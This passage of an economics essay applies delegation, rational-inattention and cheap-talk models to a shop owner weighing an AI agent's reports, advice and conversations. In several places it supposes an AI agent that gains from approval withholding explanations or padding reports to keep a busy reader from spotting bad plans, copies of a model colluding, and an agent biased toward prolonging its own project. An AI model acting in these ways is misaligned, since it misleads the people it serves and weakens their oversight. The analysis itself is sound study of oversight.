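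The receiver in their model has to approve or refuse a proposal that always benefits the sender but may harm the receiver. Suppose someone proposes a new payment plan to the shop owner, who would gain £40 if it suits the shop and lose £40 if it doesn't. She thinks there is a 40% chance that it does, so she will approve it only if she understands it and can see that it suits her. An effort of y costs her £20 × y². If a hurried employee explains the plan at half effort, her best response is an effort of 0.2, and she has a one in ten chance of understanding it. If an AI agent explains it at full effort, because writing takes it no effort, her best response is 0.4 and her chance rises to four in ten.

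Beyond that point, making the plan easier to write doesn't help, because only her own effort limits her understanding. The agent can help only by making the plan easier to follow. If a clearer explanation halved the effort she needs to follow it, her chance of understanding would rise to eight in ten.

The result is different if the owner thinks the plan probably suits her and would approve it without understanding it. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the plan suits her either. An explanation can then only reduce the chance of approval, because it would change her decision only if it showed her that the plan was bad. An agent that gains from approval will therefore explain nothing, even if explaining takes no effort. Dewatripont and Tirole say that the agent in this case has real authority, meaning effective control over a decision that formally belongs to someone else. The owner can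 be worse off than if she trusted the agent slightly less, because it would then have had to explain the plan to get her approval.

If the agent does know whether the plan suits her, a better outcome is possible. She can treat a missing or confusing explanation as a sign that the plan is bad, so the agent has to explain its good plans to get them approved. But this works only if she makes the effort to follow the explanations, and that gets harder to justify as her trust in the agent grows.

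When writing takes no effort, it is also easier to bury the reader in detail. Dewatripont and Tirole mention managers who flood a board of directors with minor information, and patent attorneys who cite piles of mildly relevant patents to keep a hurried examiner from the important ones. They sketch a model in which the reader has time for only one piece of information. Suppose the owner can read one page, and some plans take one page to explain and others two. The agent knows how many pages each plan needs and whether the plan suits the owner. When it doesn't, the agent sends two pages even if one would be enough, so that she can't finish reading.

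If she thinks that 80% of plans suit her, and the stakes are still £40 either way, her best policy depends on how many plans need the second page. If more than a quarter do, she should approve two-page plans without understanding them, and every bad plan gets through. If fewer than a quarter do, she should refuse anything longer than a page. Padding then stops working, but she also loses the good plans that needed the space. If she had time to read both pages, the agent would have no reason to pad. An AI agent can produce the extra pages with no effort, and one whose training rewarded approvals might learn to do so without anybody intending it.

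### Limited reports as a reason to delegate

The owner in the deposit example cannot promise in advance how she will respond to a report. Contract theory usually assumes that she can, and this tends to favour keeping control. According to the revelation principle, delegation can never do better than a head who hears everything the others know and has committed to a response to every possible report.

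Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, object that such a contract would be impractical to write because it would need a clause for every possible combination of reports. They limit the number of clauses and compare two arrangements. In one, the principal hears short reports from two agents and decides everything. In the other, she contracts with one agent, who then contracts with the second. Under their conditions, delegation does at least as well whatever the limit, and strictly better when the two agents' work needs coordinating and the second agent's report is worth hearing.

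In one of their examples, either of two contractors could do a job. Each contractor's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from £0 to £100, and only he knows it. If the shop owner could hear both costs exactly, and had set payments that made honesty worthwhile, she would pay £66.67 on average. If each contractor can say only "low" or "high", one after the other, she sometimes gives the job to the wrong one, and her average payment rises to £68.75. If she instead hires the first contractor, hears one word from him, and lets him either do the job or pass it to the second, her average payment is £67.19, because he knows his own cost exactly and so makes a better choice than she could.

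She can get this result only if she can see who did the work. Left alone, the first contractor would offer the second too little, hoping to keep the difference, and would do many jobs that the second could have done more cheaply. She counters this by reducing his fee if he keeps the job. If she cannot tell who did it, she cannot adjust the fee, and her average payment rises to £75, well above what she would pay if she had kept the decision.

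Melumad and colleagues also assume that the contractors don't mind risk, that they don't collude, and that the first commits to his contract before approaching the second. When the contract has room for many clauses, short reports do little damage, and central control is better if any of these conditions fails. Other limits on communication can also favour central control. Celik, Shin and Strausz (2017), in *Organizational Structures and Manipulable Aggregate Information*, study a head who can process only the combined report of two units. Delegation is better when each unit is likely to be efficient, and central control when each is likely to be inefficient.

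An AI agent that delegates parts of a job to other agents is in the same position as the first contractor. Its owner can log which agent did what, so the monitoring condition may be easier to meet than with people. Collusion may be harder to rule out, particularly between copies of the same model.

An owner can also learn more from delegating a decision than from a report. If the agent pays a £650 deposit and she knows that it overpays by £50, she can work out that the right figure was £600. As an adviser, the same agent could credibly have told her only that the deposit should be "high", meaning anything from £467 to £1,000. She can use the exact figure in a related decision she makes herself, such as how much stock to order. *Delegation and Information Revelation* (Gautier and Paolini, 2000) analyses the case where a principal delegates the first of two linked decisions and makes the second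 herself. The agent may distort the first decision to influence the second, but in the model she can still infer everything it knew.

### Instructions take time too

Delegation also requires messages from the owner to the agent about what the owner wants. Dewatripont and Tirole observe that a subordinate must understand the boss's objective before he can carry out a task. An AI agent can read with almost no effort, so its understanding is limited by the effort the owner puts into writing.

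Suppose the right deposit varies by up to £100 in either direction, depending on how keen she is to keep the supplier, and the agent doesn't know how keen she is. Its £50 bias and this ignorance together cost the shop about £2.33 per payment. If she tells it "less", "the usual" or "more", the cost falls to about £1.15. An instruction with six levels would save only another 11p.

If she takes fifteen minutes, worth £12, to settle on the instruction and write it down, she recovers the £12 after eleven payments. That takes most of a year if the agent handles one deposit a month, but about two days if it makes 200 similar payments a month. When she decides for herself, she can apply her wishes without putting them into words, so for a decision she will face only once, reading a report may take less of her time than writing instructions. If the agent will use the same instructions many times,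 the time she spends writing them becomes negligible per use.

The saving also depends on how the owner writes the instructions. Melumad and colleagues point out that, with a single agent, a limit on reports alone generally favours delegation, because the agent can still fit its action to everything it knows. But if the owner has to list every permitted payment as a separate clause, the agent can choose only from that list, and she could do just as well by hearing a short report and ordering one of those payments herself. She can avoid the list with a short rule that covers many cases, such as "pay whatever you think is right, up to £800". Melumad and colleagues accept that a simple formula can sometimes replace a list, but they expect this to fail when the right decision depends on many things, such as quality, quantity and the state of technology.

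## What a busy reader will check

The rule for valuing a consultation treated the share of errors a reviewer catches as fixed. In practice, that share depends on how hard she chooses to look, and she has less reason to look hard at proposals that are nearly always right. The economic theory of rational inattention assumes that people decide how much to learn by weighing the value of the knowledge against the effort of acquiring it. Economists can use this theory to work out how accurate an AI adviser must be before a sensible reader stops checking it altogether.

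### The price of being sure

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, treated a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, which limits how closely her actions can reflect the facts. Later models often drop the fixed limit and let her learn as much as she likes, but each unit of information takes the same amount of effort, κ (the Greek letter kappa).

The units come from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. If she gives probability q to one answer to a yes-or-no question, her entropy is −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), where ln is the natural logarithm. Her entropy is 0.69 when she thinks both answers are equally likely, 0.20 when she is 95% sure of one, 0.06 when she is 99% sure and zero when she is certain. A check costs κ times the average amount by which it lowers her entropy.

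Suppose the shop owner's AI agent reads suppliers' invoices and recommends paying or disputing each one. A wrong decision either way costs the shop £100, which is the stake, s. If the owner's κ is £20, becoming certain about a question with 50/50 odds would take about £14 worth of her effort.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how such a person chooses. She sometimes picks the wrong option, because complete certainty isn't worth the effort. The probability that she picks option i is

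P_i e^(v_i/κ) ÷ the sum of P_j e^(v_j/κ) over all the options j,

where v_i is what option i is really worth in the case in front of her, and P_i is how often she picks it across all such cases. The P terms pull her towards whatever looked good in advance, and the v terms pull her towards whatever is actually good. As κ rises, the v terms matter less and she relies more on what she already believed. The exponentials depend on the entropy cost. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, showed that other ways of pricing information can lead to other standard choice rules.

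### When a reader stops checking

The owner has two options for each invoice, to follow the AI's recommendation or to reverse it. Suppose the AI is right with probability q, and she follows it in a share P of cases. By the rule above, she follows a correct recommendation with probability

P e^(s/κ) ÷ (P e^(s/κ) + 1 − P),

and a wrong one with probability

P ÷ (P + (1 − P) e^(s/κ)).

The first of these happens in a share q of cases and the second in the rest, and together they must add up to P. Solving for P gives

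P = q/(1 − e^(−s/κ)) − (1 − q)/(e^(s/κ) − 1).

P rises with q and reaches 1 when q/(1 − q) equals e^(s/κ). So the owner follows every recommendation without checking once

ln(q/(1 − q)) ≥ s/κ.

The left side is 2.9 for an AI that is right 95% of the time, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. With a stake of £100 and a κ of £20, s/κ is 5, so she checks the AI at 95% and 99% but not at 99.9%. A check is useful only if it might change her mind, and above an accuracy of 99.3% that is too unlikely to justify the effort.

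| AI's accuracy | Stake up to which she doesn't check | Her effort on a £100 invoice | Wrong recommendations she stops | Final decisions that are right | Gain from consulting her, before any delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | £28 | £9.20 | 97% | 99.3% | £10.13 |
| 95% | £59 | £3.17 | 87% | 99.3% | £1.16 |
| 99% | £92 | £0.32 | 33% | 99.3% | £0.01 |
| 99.9% | £138 | none | 0% | 99.9% | none |

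The owner's catch rate falls from 97% to 33% and then to zero as the AI improves. The final decisions are equally good in the first three rows because she always checks until she is 99.3% sure. Raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 99% therefore saves her almost all her effort but doesn't prevent any more mistakes. Beyond 99.3%, consulting her has the same outcome as delegating, except that she has to open the message and the invoice waits for her. Even at 99%, delegating is better if the delay costs more than a penny or so.

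A busier owner stops checking sooner. If κ doubles to £40, the cutoff falls to 92%, so she lets through every mistake made by an AI that is right 95% of the time. But if she remembers a dispute with a supplier, she starts from a lower q for that supplier's invoice and may still check it.

The two kinds of mistake rarely cost the same. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt derive the same cutoff and extend it to cases where the costs differ. If wrongly paying costs the shop £100 and wrongly disputing costs £20, the owner pays without checking only if the recommendation to pay is at least 99.6% likely to be right, but she disputes without checking if the recommendation to dispute is at least 63% likely to be right.

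The cutoff applies to what the owner knows about each recommendation, so it matters whether the AI tells her which ones are doubtful. Suppose nine invoices in ten are easy, and the AI is right on 99.9% of those and 91% of the rest, for an average of 99%. If she knows only the average, she spends about 31p of effort per invoice, and 6.7 decisions in a thousand are wrong. If the AI marks the hard invoices, she checks only those. Her effort rises to 52p per invoice, but only 1.6 decisions in a thousand are wrong, and having fewer wrong decisions saves the shop 51p per invoice.

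The formula has an obvious weakness because it estimates the effort of a check only from how much doubt the check removes. The effort also depends on where the evidence is. Looking up a bank account number and reading a forty-page contract could remove the same amount of doubt, but reading the contract takes much longer.

### Advice that creates work

In the invoice example, AI advice can only save the owner effort. Boyacı and colleagues study a kind of machine input that can increase a person's effort. In their model, a person has to judge whether something is good or bad, and the machine gives her accurate but incomplete information that takes her no effort to get. If the machine finds a problem, the matter is settled. If it finds none, the thing is more likely to be good, but she still has to judge for herself.

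Medical diagnosis is an example, with "good" meaning that the patient has the disease. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients have it, and that the doctor has so little time that a mistake either way costs only twice κ. She then examines patients only if their chance of being ill is between 12% and 88%. Here the chance is 5%, so she sends everyone home without an examination and misses all 50. Now suppose a machine correctly rules out the disease in 800 patients and flags the other 200, who include all 50 sick ones. Each flagged patient has a 25% chance of being ill, so the doctor examines all 200. She finds 30 of the sick patients, misses 20 and diagnoses about four healthy patients as ill.

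Total mistakes fall from 50 to 24, and Boyacı and colleagues prove that the machine never lowers overall accuracy in this model. But false alarms rise from zero to four, and the doctor goes from making no effort to making some. ESMT Berlin, the business school where Boyacı and de Véricourt work, warns of more misdiagnosed patients when a disease is rare and time is short. In the model, the extra misdiagnosed patients are healthy people diagnosed as sick.

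If the doctor had more time, so that the loss from a mistake was five times κ, she would examine all 1,000 patients without the machine and use about a third less effort with it. So the machine increases her effort when her attention is scarce, because it raises doubts she would otherwise have ignored. The extra effort may be worthwhile, as it is here, but someone who installed the machine to free up her time would be disappointed.

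### Advice that stops a useful check

The result that advice never lowers accuracy depends on there being only two possibilities. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study a person who receives AI advice, decides how much to investigate, and then acts. They judge the advice by the quality of her final decision and leave out her effort, because in many settings she alone bears it and others can't easily observe it.

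They prove that when the world has only two possible states, advice never lowers decision quality on average. This holds for any options and payoffs, and for a broad family of information costs that includes the entropy cost. With two states, the reader is unsure about only one thing, and advice can only raise or lower her confidence about it. With three, she can have several separate doubts, and settling one may remove her reason to look into another.

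In their example, a doctor chooses whether to treat a patient. Of every 100 patients, 30 have a mild condition and gain 1 point from treatment, 60 have a condition that makes treatment harmful and lose 3 points, and 10 are severely ill and gain 3 points. Untreated patients get zero. The doctor loses 1 point for each unit of information.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients treated (of 10) | 8.6 | 10 |
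| Mildly ill patients treated (of 30) | 13.3 | 0 |
| Patients harmed by treatment (of 60) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Patients' total gain, in points | 36.4 | 30 |
| Doctor's effort, in points | 24.4 | 0 |

Without AI, the doctor examines all 100 patients, mainly to find the severely ill. She also finds nearly half of the mildly ill this way and treats them too. The AI then identifies exactly which ten patients are severely ill but gives her no other information, and she treats those ten. Of the other 90, the third who are mildly ill would each gain 1 point from treatment, and the rest would each lose 3. Finding the mildly ill is no longer worth the effort of examining everybody, so she stops examining patients, and their total gain from treatment falls by 17.6%.

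The doctor is better off because her effort falls by more than the patients lose. If her time is worth what she thinks it is, the AI raises the total from 12 points to 30. With the entropy cost, advice always improves this combined total, although Chen, Lin and Huang give an example with a different cost in which both figures fall. Whether the advice does harm therefore depends on whether the doctor's saved effort counts, and a patient with the mild condition gets nothing from that saving. An AI that treated the ten flagged patients by itself would also get 30 points, so consultation again does no better than delegation.

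Gradually improving the advice can make decisions worse before it makes them better. If the AI told the doctor exactly which condition each patient had, the total gain would be 60 points. But if it only sometimes flagged the severe cases, the gain would be between 36.4 and 30 points, shrinking as the flags became more frequent. Chen, Lin and Huang prove that wherever harmful advice is possible, there is a path of steadily more informative advice along which decision quality first falls and then rises. Making the advice easier to understand can also do harm. If reading the AI's flag took more effort per unit of information than examining the patient, the doctor would ignore the flag and examine everyone, for a gain of 36.4 points.

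Advice can also move attention to the wrong place. In another of their examples, a person sorts cases into three urgent categories and one routine category. She earns 30 points for each urgent case she sorts correctly and 5 for each routine one. Routine cases make up 62% of the total. She loses 100 points for each unit of information she uses, so she can never look very closely. Without AI, she does best to ignore the routine category, and she gets 40% of the urgent cases right.

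In four cases out of five, the AI then reports that the case is more likely to be routine, which raises the probability that it is routine from 62% to 70%. "Routine" becomes the best guess, worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points, compared with 0.1 × 30 = 3 for any one urgent category. She now labels about 85% of these cases routine. She gets 77% of the routine cases right, up from none, but only 19% of the urgent ones. The example matters mostly because the average score, which falls by less than 1%, hides how few urgent cases she gets right. A hospital that tracked only the share of correct labels would see a large improvement.

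For sorting problems with the entropy cost, Chen, Lin and Huang show that advice can do this kind of damage only if there are at least four categories and the stakes differ between them. Much of the work people do with AI advice meets both conditions, including medical triage and content moderation.

One possible safeguard is for experts to make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. According to Wolczynski and colleagues, experts in many high-stakes settings work this way. ClearRead Xray, a program that hundreds of institutions use, advises radiologists only after they have interpreted the image. The advice then cannot replace the radiologist's first look, but she may still look less carefully if she expects the software to catch the serious cases. This order also gives up most of the time that the advice could have saved.

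### Leaving things out on purpose

A summary writer might also improve decisions by withholding information. *Optimal Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2022) studies a sender who wants the reader to decide well but doesn't bear the reader's effort, such as a teacher who wants a student to do well in an exam. The sender should always provide everything when there are two possible states, but providing less can be better when there are three.

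In the example, the answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may give any number between −1 and 1, and scores 4 minus the square of his error. The effort of learning is κ times the squared distance between his old and new beliefs, a simpler measure than entropy. He will bother to distinguish two messages only if the squared difference between the answers they lead to is at least κ times the squared distance between the beliefs they lead to. So he learns to tell "true" from "false" if κ is at most 2, but "true" from "uncertain" only if κ is at most 0.5.

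Suppose κ is 0.85 and four of the twelve questions are true, four are false and four are uncertain. Given the full answer key, the student sorts the questions into "probably true" and "probably false", with two uncertain questions in each pile. He answers 2/3 for the first pile and −2/3 for the second, and scores 45.3 out of 48. The teacher could instead give him a key that marks three questions as true, three as false and six as uncertain, where the six include one that is really true and one that is really false. The beliefs for "true" and "uncertain" are now closer together but still lead to the same difference in his answers, so the distinction becomes worth learning. He learns the whole key and scores 46.

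The student could have ignored the same details in the full key, but he preferred an easier shortcut, which the shorter key removes. Lipnowski and colleagues call this downplaying. When attention takes more effort, the teacher does better to exaggerate, emphasising only the positive or the negative side of the uncertain questions. They mention a similar case from earlier work by Lester, Persico and Visschers, in which a judge can reduce a jury's sentencing errors by excluding some evidence.

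Like the teacher, an AI system that summarises a patient's records for a doctor, or a loan file for a bank employee, could help by merging distinctions that matter little, so that the reader spends her effort on the ones that matter most. The student scores better with the shorter key, but his effort, measured in exam points, rises from 2.3 to 4.25, so by his own reckoning he is worse off. In this model, withholding information can never make the reader better off, because a reader who has everything can ignore any part of it. A shop owner who reads a summary for her own benefit should therefore want the AI to make everything available and let her skip what she likes. Withholding makes sense only when other people depend on her decision and she would otherwise put in less effort than they would want.

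The student in the model also knows how the teacher made the key, so "uncertain" doesn't mislead him. An AI that described established facts as uncertain without explaining its policy would give its reader false information. When a decision has only two possible states, such as whether an invoice is correct, there is no reason in the model to withhold anything. A short summary may still help there because long messages take effort to decode, which Lipnowski and colleagues leave out.

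### How people weigh AI advice in practice

The theory predicts some of what looks like poor judgement in studies of AI advice. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the owner in the invoice example accepts 13% of its wrong recommendations and occasionally reverses a correct one, as real experts do. It also makes sense that experts take longer over advice that contradicts them. When an expert and an equally reliable AI disagree, each is equally likely to be right, which is when a check is worth most. On a £100 invoice, the owner would put in about £13 worth of effort if the odds were even and £3 if she were 95% sure. Chen, Lin and Huang also cite Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) for evidence that AI predictions can crowd out human effort, as the theory implies.

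Other findings are harder to reconcile with it. Chen, Lin and Huang cite studies of correlation neglect, the mistake of counting overlapping information twice. Suppose the owner and the AI are each right about 80% of invoices. If they judge independently and agree, the recommendation is 94% likely to be right, and with a κ of £20 she could reasonably stop checking invoices with a stake of up to £55. If both relied on the same faulty delivery note, their agreement adds no information, and she should stop checking only invoices with a stake of up to £28. An owner who wrongly treats the two judgements as independent will check too few invoices.

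Wolczynski and colleagues cite research showing that whether people accept AI advice depends on the confidence the AI reports and on their confidence in their own judgement, which may be mistaken. Displaying the AI's confidence doesn't reliably lead people to accept the right advice.

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) describes an online experiment in which 901 people received advice from decision aids that made different kinds of errors. People thought that aids with human-like errors were more useful, accurate and predictable, and they were more likely to give way when such an aid disagreed with them. This can be sensible. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and two aids are each right 80% of the time. The human-like aid shares half of the person's mistakes, and the other aid shares none of them. The human-like aid is then right in 75% of its disagreements with the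 person. The other aid is right in only 60%, because it makes mistakes on questions that people find easy.

The dissimilar aid could still help more. In this example, someone who always knew whether to trust themselves or the aid could get every question right with the dissimilar aid, but only 85% with the human-like one. In the experiment, the dissimilar aids disagreed with people more often, so they influenced more decisions, and they improved accuracy slightly more. But the gap between actual and possible accuracy was also significantly larger with them. People seem to have had trouble telling when to trust the aid over themselves. The experiment predates today's language models, which people may treat differently.

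In the worst results, people do worse with AI than they would have done alone. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a survey that found 56 papers reporting this outcome, published between January 2020 and June 2023. The count doesn't show how common such failures are, but it conflicts with the models above for decisions with two possible states, where a rational reader cannot end up worse off. In decisions with more possible states, the reader could have made a mistake or sensibly decided to stop checking. Chen, Lin and Huang recommend recording which tests people order and which records they open, as well as their final decisions, so that researchers can tell these explanations apart.

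All the formulas also assume that the reader knows how accurate the AI is. Suppose the shop owner believes her AI is right 99.9% of the time, but the true figure is 95%. She checks nothing and loses £5 per £100 invoice on average. If she had known the true figure, her effort and the remaining mistakes would have cost £3.84, so her misplaced trust costs £1.16 per invoice. Suppose instead that she believes the AI is right 80% of the time, but the true figure is 99.9%. She does £9.20 worth of checking on each invoice, and because she sometimes reverses a correct recommendation, the final decisions are slightly worse than the AI's own. Her misplaced distrust costs about £9.27 per invoice.

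## How much conversation fits before a deadline

The reader in those models gets one report and then decides. The shop owner could also ask follow-up questions until the payment is due. Each round takes more of her attention and delays the payment further, so the number of rounds worth having depends on what each one adds. When nobody can verify what the agent writes, it isn't obvious that a second round could add anything, because the agent knew everything at the start and the owner has learned nothing since then that she could tell it.

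Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, proved that long conversations can nevertheless achieve more than a single message, even when only one side has any information. Wolitzky explains that every such conversation reduces to alternating between a message from the informed side and a joint lottery that neither side can rig. Aumann and Hart's results cover games with a finite number of possibilities, so they don't strictly apply to the deposit, which can be any sum up to £1,000. But Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *The art of conversation*, found the same effect in a version of the standard model of advice where the two sides talk face to face before the expert writes a report.

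### A second round that might not happen

Wolitzky works through an example with a bias of 0.1, or £100 for the shop. With a single message, the agent can credibly say only whether the right deposit is below or above £300, and the owner pays £150 or £650. The longer conversation has three steps:

1. The agent says whether the deposit should be below or above £200. If it says "below", the owner pays £100 and the conversation ends.
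2. If it says "above", the two sides hold a lottery that lets the agent continue with a probability of 5/9.
3. If the agent may continue, it says whether the deposit should be below or above £400, and the owner pays £300 or £700. If it may not, she pays £600.

The lottery keeps the agent honest in the first step. Suppose the right deposit is £200, so the agent would like to pay £300. If it says "below", the owner pays £100, which is £200 too little. If it says "above", there is a 5/9 chance that the owner pays £300 and a 4/9 chance that the owner pays £600, which is £300 too much. Losses grow with the square of the error, and 200² equals 4/9 of 300², so the agent is indifferent. For any smaller deposit, it prefers to say "below". If the second round were certain to happen, an agent with a deposit just under £200 would say "above" to get its £300, and the owner could no longer trust the first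 message.

The owner always wants to hear more, so she can't be trusted to run the lottery alone, and the agent can't either. Each picks a whole number from 0 to 8 at random, and they reveal their numbers at the same time. They add the numbers, subtract 9 if the total is 9 or more, and let the agent continue if the result is from 0 to 4. For example, if she picks 7 and the agent picks 4, the result is 2 and the agent continues. As long as one side picks at random, all nine results are equally likely, whatever number the other side picks. Economists call this a jointly controlled lottery.

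After a losing draw, the owner would still want to ask the question. If the agent expected her to, the second round would be certain again and the first answer would be worthless. The model avoids this because both sides treat anything said after a losing draw as meaningless, which is hard to imagine in a real shop. A deadline that neither side controls, and that sometimes falls before the second round, would be a better way to keep that round uncertain.

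### What the extra round is worth

As before, a £100 error costs the shop £4. When the draw lets the agent continue, the remaining errors cost an average of £7.73 per deposit, and when it doesn't, they cost £17.33. The average over both is £12.00 (a loss of 0.0300), compared with £12.33 (0.0308) for a single message, so the second round saves 33p per deposit.

More rounds would not help. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) proved in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* that no exchange of unverifiable messages can bring the owner's loss below b(1 − b)/3, even if a neutral mediator passes the messages on. For a bias b of 0.1, that limit is exactly 0.03. An arrangement reaches it only if the agent gets precisely the payment it wants when the right deposit is zero. In the three-step conversation, the agent in that case wants to pay £100, says "below", and gets £100. With a single message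 it would get £150.

Two rounds reach the limit for any bias up to 1/8, or £125. For larger biases, Goltsman and colleagues show that no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can reach it. A mediator still can, by adding noise. For the £100 bias, software between the agent and the owner could pass on one of three reports, "up to £40", "£40 to £320" or "above £320", and replace the agent's report with the lowest one about once in every 126 deposits. Because the owner knows that "up to £40" may be a replacement, she pays £100 when she sees it instead of £20. The agent is then willing to admit that a deposit should be small, since £100 is closer than £20 to what it would pay. This also brings the average cost down to £12.00, but takes only one message instead of two rounds.

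The limit shows how little there is to gain from talking longer:

| Agent's bias | Cost per deposit, one message | Least it can cost with any amount of talk | Cost with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £6.37 | £6.33 | £1.00 |
| £100 | £12.33 | £12.00 | £4.00 |
| £200 | £24.33 | £21.33 | £16.00 |
| £270 | £33.33 (no information) | £26.28 | £29.16 |
| £300 | £33.33 (no information) | £28.00 | £36.00 |

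In this model, no conversation of any length can beat delegation when the bias is below £250, because delegation then costs less than the limit. Above £250, conversation could in principle beat both delegation and the owner's guess of £500, but by no more than about £6 per deposit. Fifteen minutes of her time costs £12, so a conversation that takes her seven and a half minutes cancels even the largest advantage.

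The conversations possible with large biases are also odd. With a bias of £300, in a two-round exchange of the kind Krishna and Morgan found, the agent first says whether the deposit is ordinary (between about £35 and £978) or extreme. If it is extreme, a lottery gives the agent about a 27% chance to say which extreme. The exchange lowers the average cost from £33.33 to about £31.70, although fewer than 6% of deposits reach the lottery.

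In *Straight Talk* (2017), Chen, Goltsman and colleagues studied a family of conversations that includes this one. Within that family, every additional round helps when the bias is between 1/8 and about 0.35, so if talk takes no time, there is no limit on the number of rounds worth having. They acknowledge that most economists see long cheap talk as "admirable, but knife-edge". They don't claim to have found the best possible conversation, and their results depend on the same simple assumptions as the deposit example. A deadline that cuts off the second round therefore does little harm when the agent alone has information and can't prove any of it.

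### When the owner has something to add

The owner may know something relevant herself, such as how a dispute with the supplier ended. But Chen (2009), in *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, found that under mild conditions the person deciding cannot credibly share such information with the agent at the outset for it to take into account.

For example, suppose the owner's memory points to either a high or a low deposit, with equal probability. If it points high, £800 is four times as likely to be right as £200, and if it points low, the reverse is true. The agent has a £100 bias. If it believes that her information points low, it can credibly tell her only whether the deposit is below or above £157. If it believes that her information points high, it can credibly distinguish three ranges, with boundaries at about £61 and £415. Her average cost per deposit is then:

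| | She tells the agent "low" | She tells the agent "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Her information points low | £11.45 | £4.83 |
| Her information points high | £19.02 | £9.49 |

The owner does better by saying "high" in either case, so the agent learns nothing from it. Chen gives an example in which the owner can reveal part of her information, but only under restrictive conditions. In general, she does about as well by letting the agent report first and then combining its report with what she knows, which saves a round. Chen sees this as a reason for information to flow from the bottom of an organisation to the top.

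*Communicating Preferences to Get Better Recommendations* (Habibi, 2022) studies a buyer who can describe her preferences before a seller describes the goods. When the goods differ in several respects, she can strictly gain by speaking first. Similarly, a shop owner choosing between suppliers could tell her AI agent that she cares more about fast delivery than price, and the agent could then decide which differences to report.

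She can also control what the agent finds out. In *Dynamic Information Revelation in Cheap Talk* (Ivanov, 2015), the decision maker chooses a test at each stage, and only the adviser sees the result. The right sequence of tests keeps the adviser honest because the adviser never knows enough to gain from lying. This might be easier with an AI agent than with an employee, since the owner can give the agent access to one file at a time. But every test adds a round, and the owner can't limit what the agent knows if it has already read everything.

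### Deciding when to act

All of these decisions are about how much to pay. *Timing Decisions in Organizations* (Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko, 2016) studies decisions about when to act, and its results are quite different. One example is closing a struggling factory. The local manager knows more than headquarters about its prospects, but he prefers to close it late because he would have to relocate. Another is launching a new product, which an ambitious product manager prefers to do early.

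Suppose the right date is equally likely to be any time between week 8 and week 16 from now. The factory manager prefers to close one week later than headquarters would if it had his information. He can say "wait" every day until his preferred date, and then say "close". When he does, headquarters can work out that it should have closed the factory a week ago. It can't go back, and waiting longer would make things worse, so it closes the factory at once. The manager therefore has no reason to misreport.

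The product manager prefers to launch a week too early. When he says "launch", headquarters infers that the right date is a week away and waits. He expects this, so he says "launch" sooner, and the reports unravel as they did with the deposits. He can credibly convey only whether the right date is before or after week 10, so headquarters launches in week 9 or week 13. Headquarters does no better by talking to him every day than by hearing from him once at the start.

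The typical errors in the two cases are:

| | Manager prefers a week late (closure) | Manager prefers a week early (launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters decides after one message at the start | 10.7 days | 10.7 days |
| Headquarters decides, and the manager advises day by day | 6.4 days | 10.7 days |
| The manager decides | 7.0 days | 7.0 days |
| The manager decides, within a time limit | 6.4 days | 6.4 days |

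Headquarters should therefore keep control over the closure, but delegate the launch if the product manager has only a weak preference for an early date. It can always postpone a launch, but it can't move a closure to a date that has already passed, so the passage of time commits it to following a manager's advice only if he prefers to act late. In this example, if the product manager wanted to launch more than about 2.3 weeks early, headquarters would do better to pick week 12 itself.

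The full model has no fixed range of dates. Its example is an oil company deciding when to drill a well, where everybody can see the oil price but only the regional manager knows how much oil there is. If drilling costs I and the well holds θ barrels, the company does best to drill when the price first reaches

β/(β − 1) × I/θ,

where β depends on how fast the price tends to grow, how much it fluctuates, and how heavily the company discounts the future. A biased manager behaves as though drilling cost a different amount. Suppose it costs £10 million, the manager acts as though it cost £12.5 million, and the well holds between 150,000 and 1 million barrels. With the growth, volatility and discount rates that Grenadier and colleagues use in their illustration, the company would like to drill a well of half a million barrels when the price reaches £38. The manager waits until £48 and then tells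 the truth.

An AI agent could plausibly be biased toward acting too early or too late. Grenadier and colleagues show that a preference for acting early has the same effect as impatience, so an agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks quickly might place orders too soon. An agent that gained from staying busy might recommend ending its own project too late. By their reasoning, the owner should keep the decision to end the project, but could let the agent decide when to order if it is only slightly hasty.

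But in their model, advice takes none of the principal's time. When the manager prefers to act late, headquarters follows his recommendation until week 15, when it stops waiting and acts. It would get the same closing dates by letting him choose any date up to week 15. Grenadier and colleagues prove that this kind of delegation with a time limit always matches consultation when the bias is towards acting late. So if reading the agent's daily reports takes any attention, the owner should delegate the decision and set a final date.

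### Being persuaded to wait

If the manager still says "wait" in week 15, headquarters can infer that the right date is between week 14 and week 16. The middle of that range is week 15, so headquarters gains nothing by waiting longer and closes the factory whatever he says. The more he prefers to delay, the earlier this final date should be. If he would like to close two weeks late, headquarters should wait until week 14, and if three weeks late, until week 13. At four weeks or more, it should ignore him and close the factory in week 12. In the oil example, the company should drill at a price of £96 even if the manager still says to wait.

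Headquarters does better if it might find out the truth on its own. In an extension of the model, random news can reveal what the manager knows. This possibility leads him to recommend acting sooner, because holding out is less likely to get him the delay he wants. The owner of an AI agent could get a similar effect from occasional spot checks. Even checks that found nothing would help her, as long as the agent's behaviour responded to the risk of being caught.

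An adviser can also delay by holding back proof. Forges analyses long conversations in which an expert can certify what he knows. In the main example, the expert does better by delaying certification than in any equilibrium where he has only one chance to certify. Someone waiting for evidence therefore can't assume it is late because it was hard to find.

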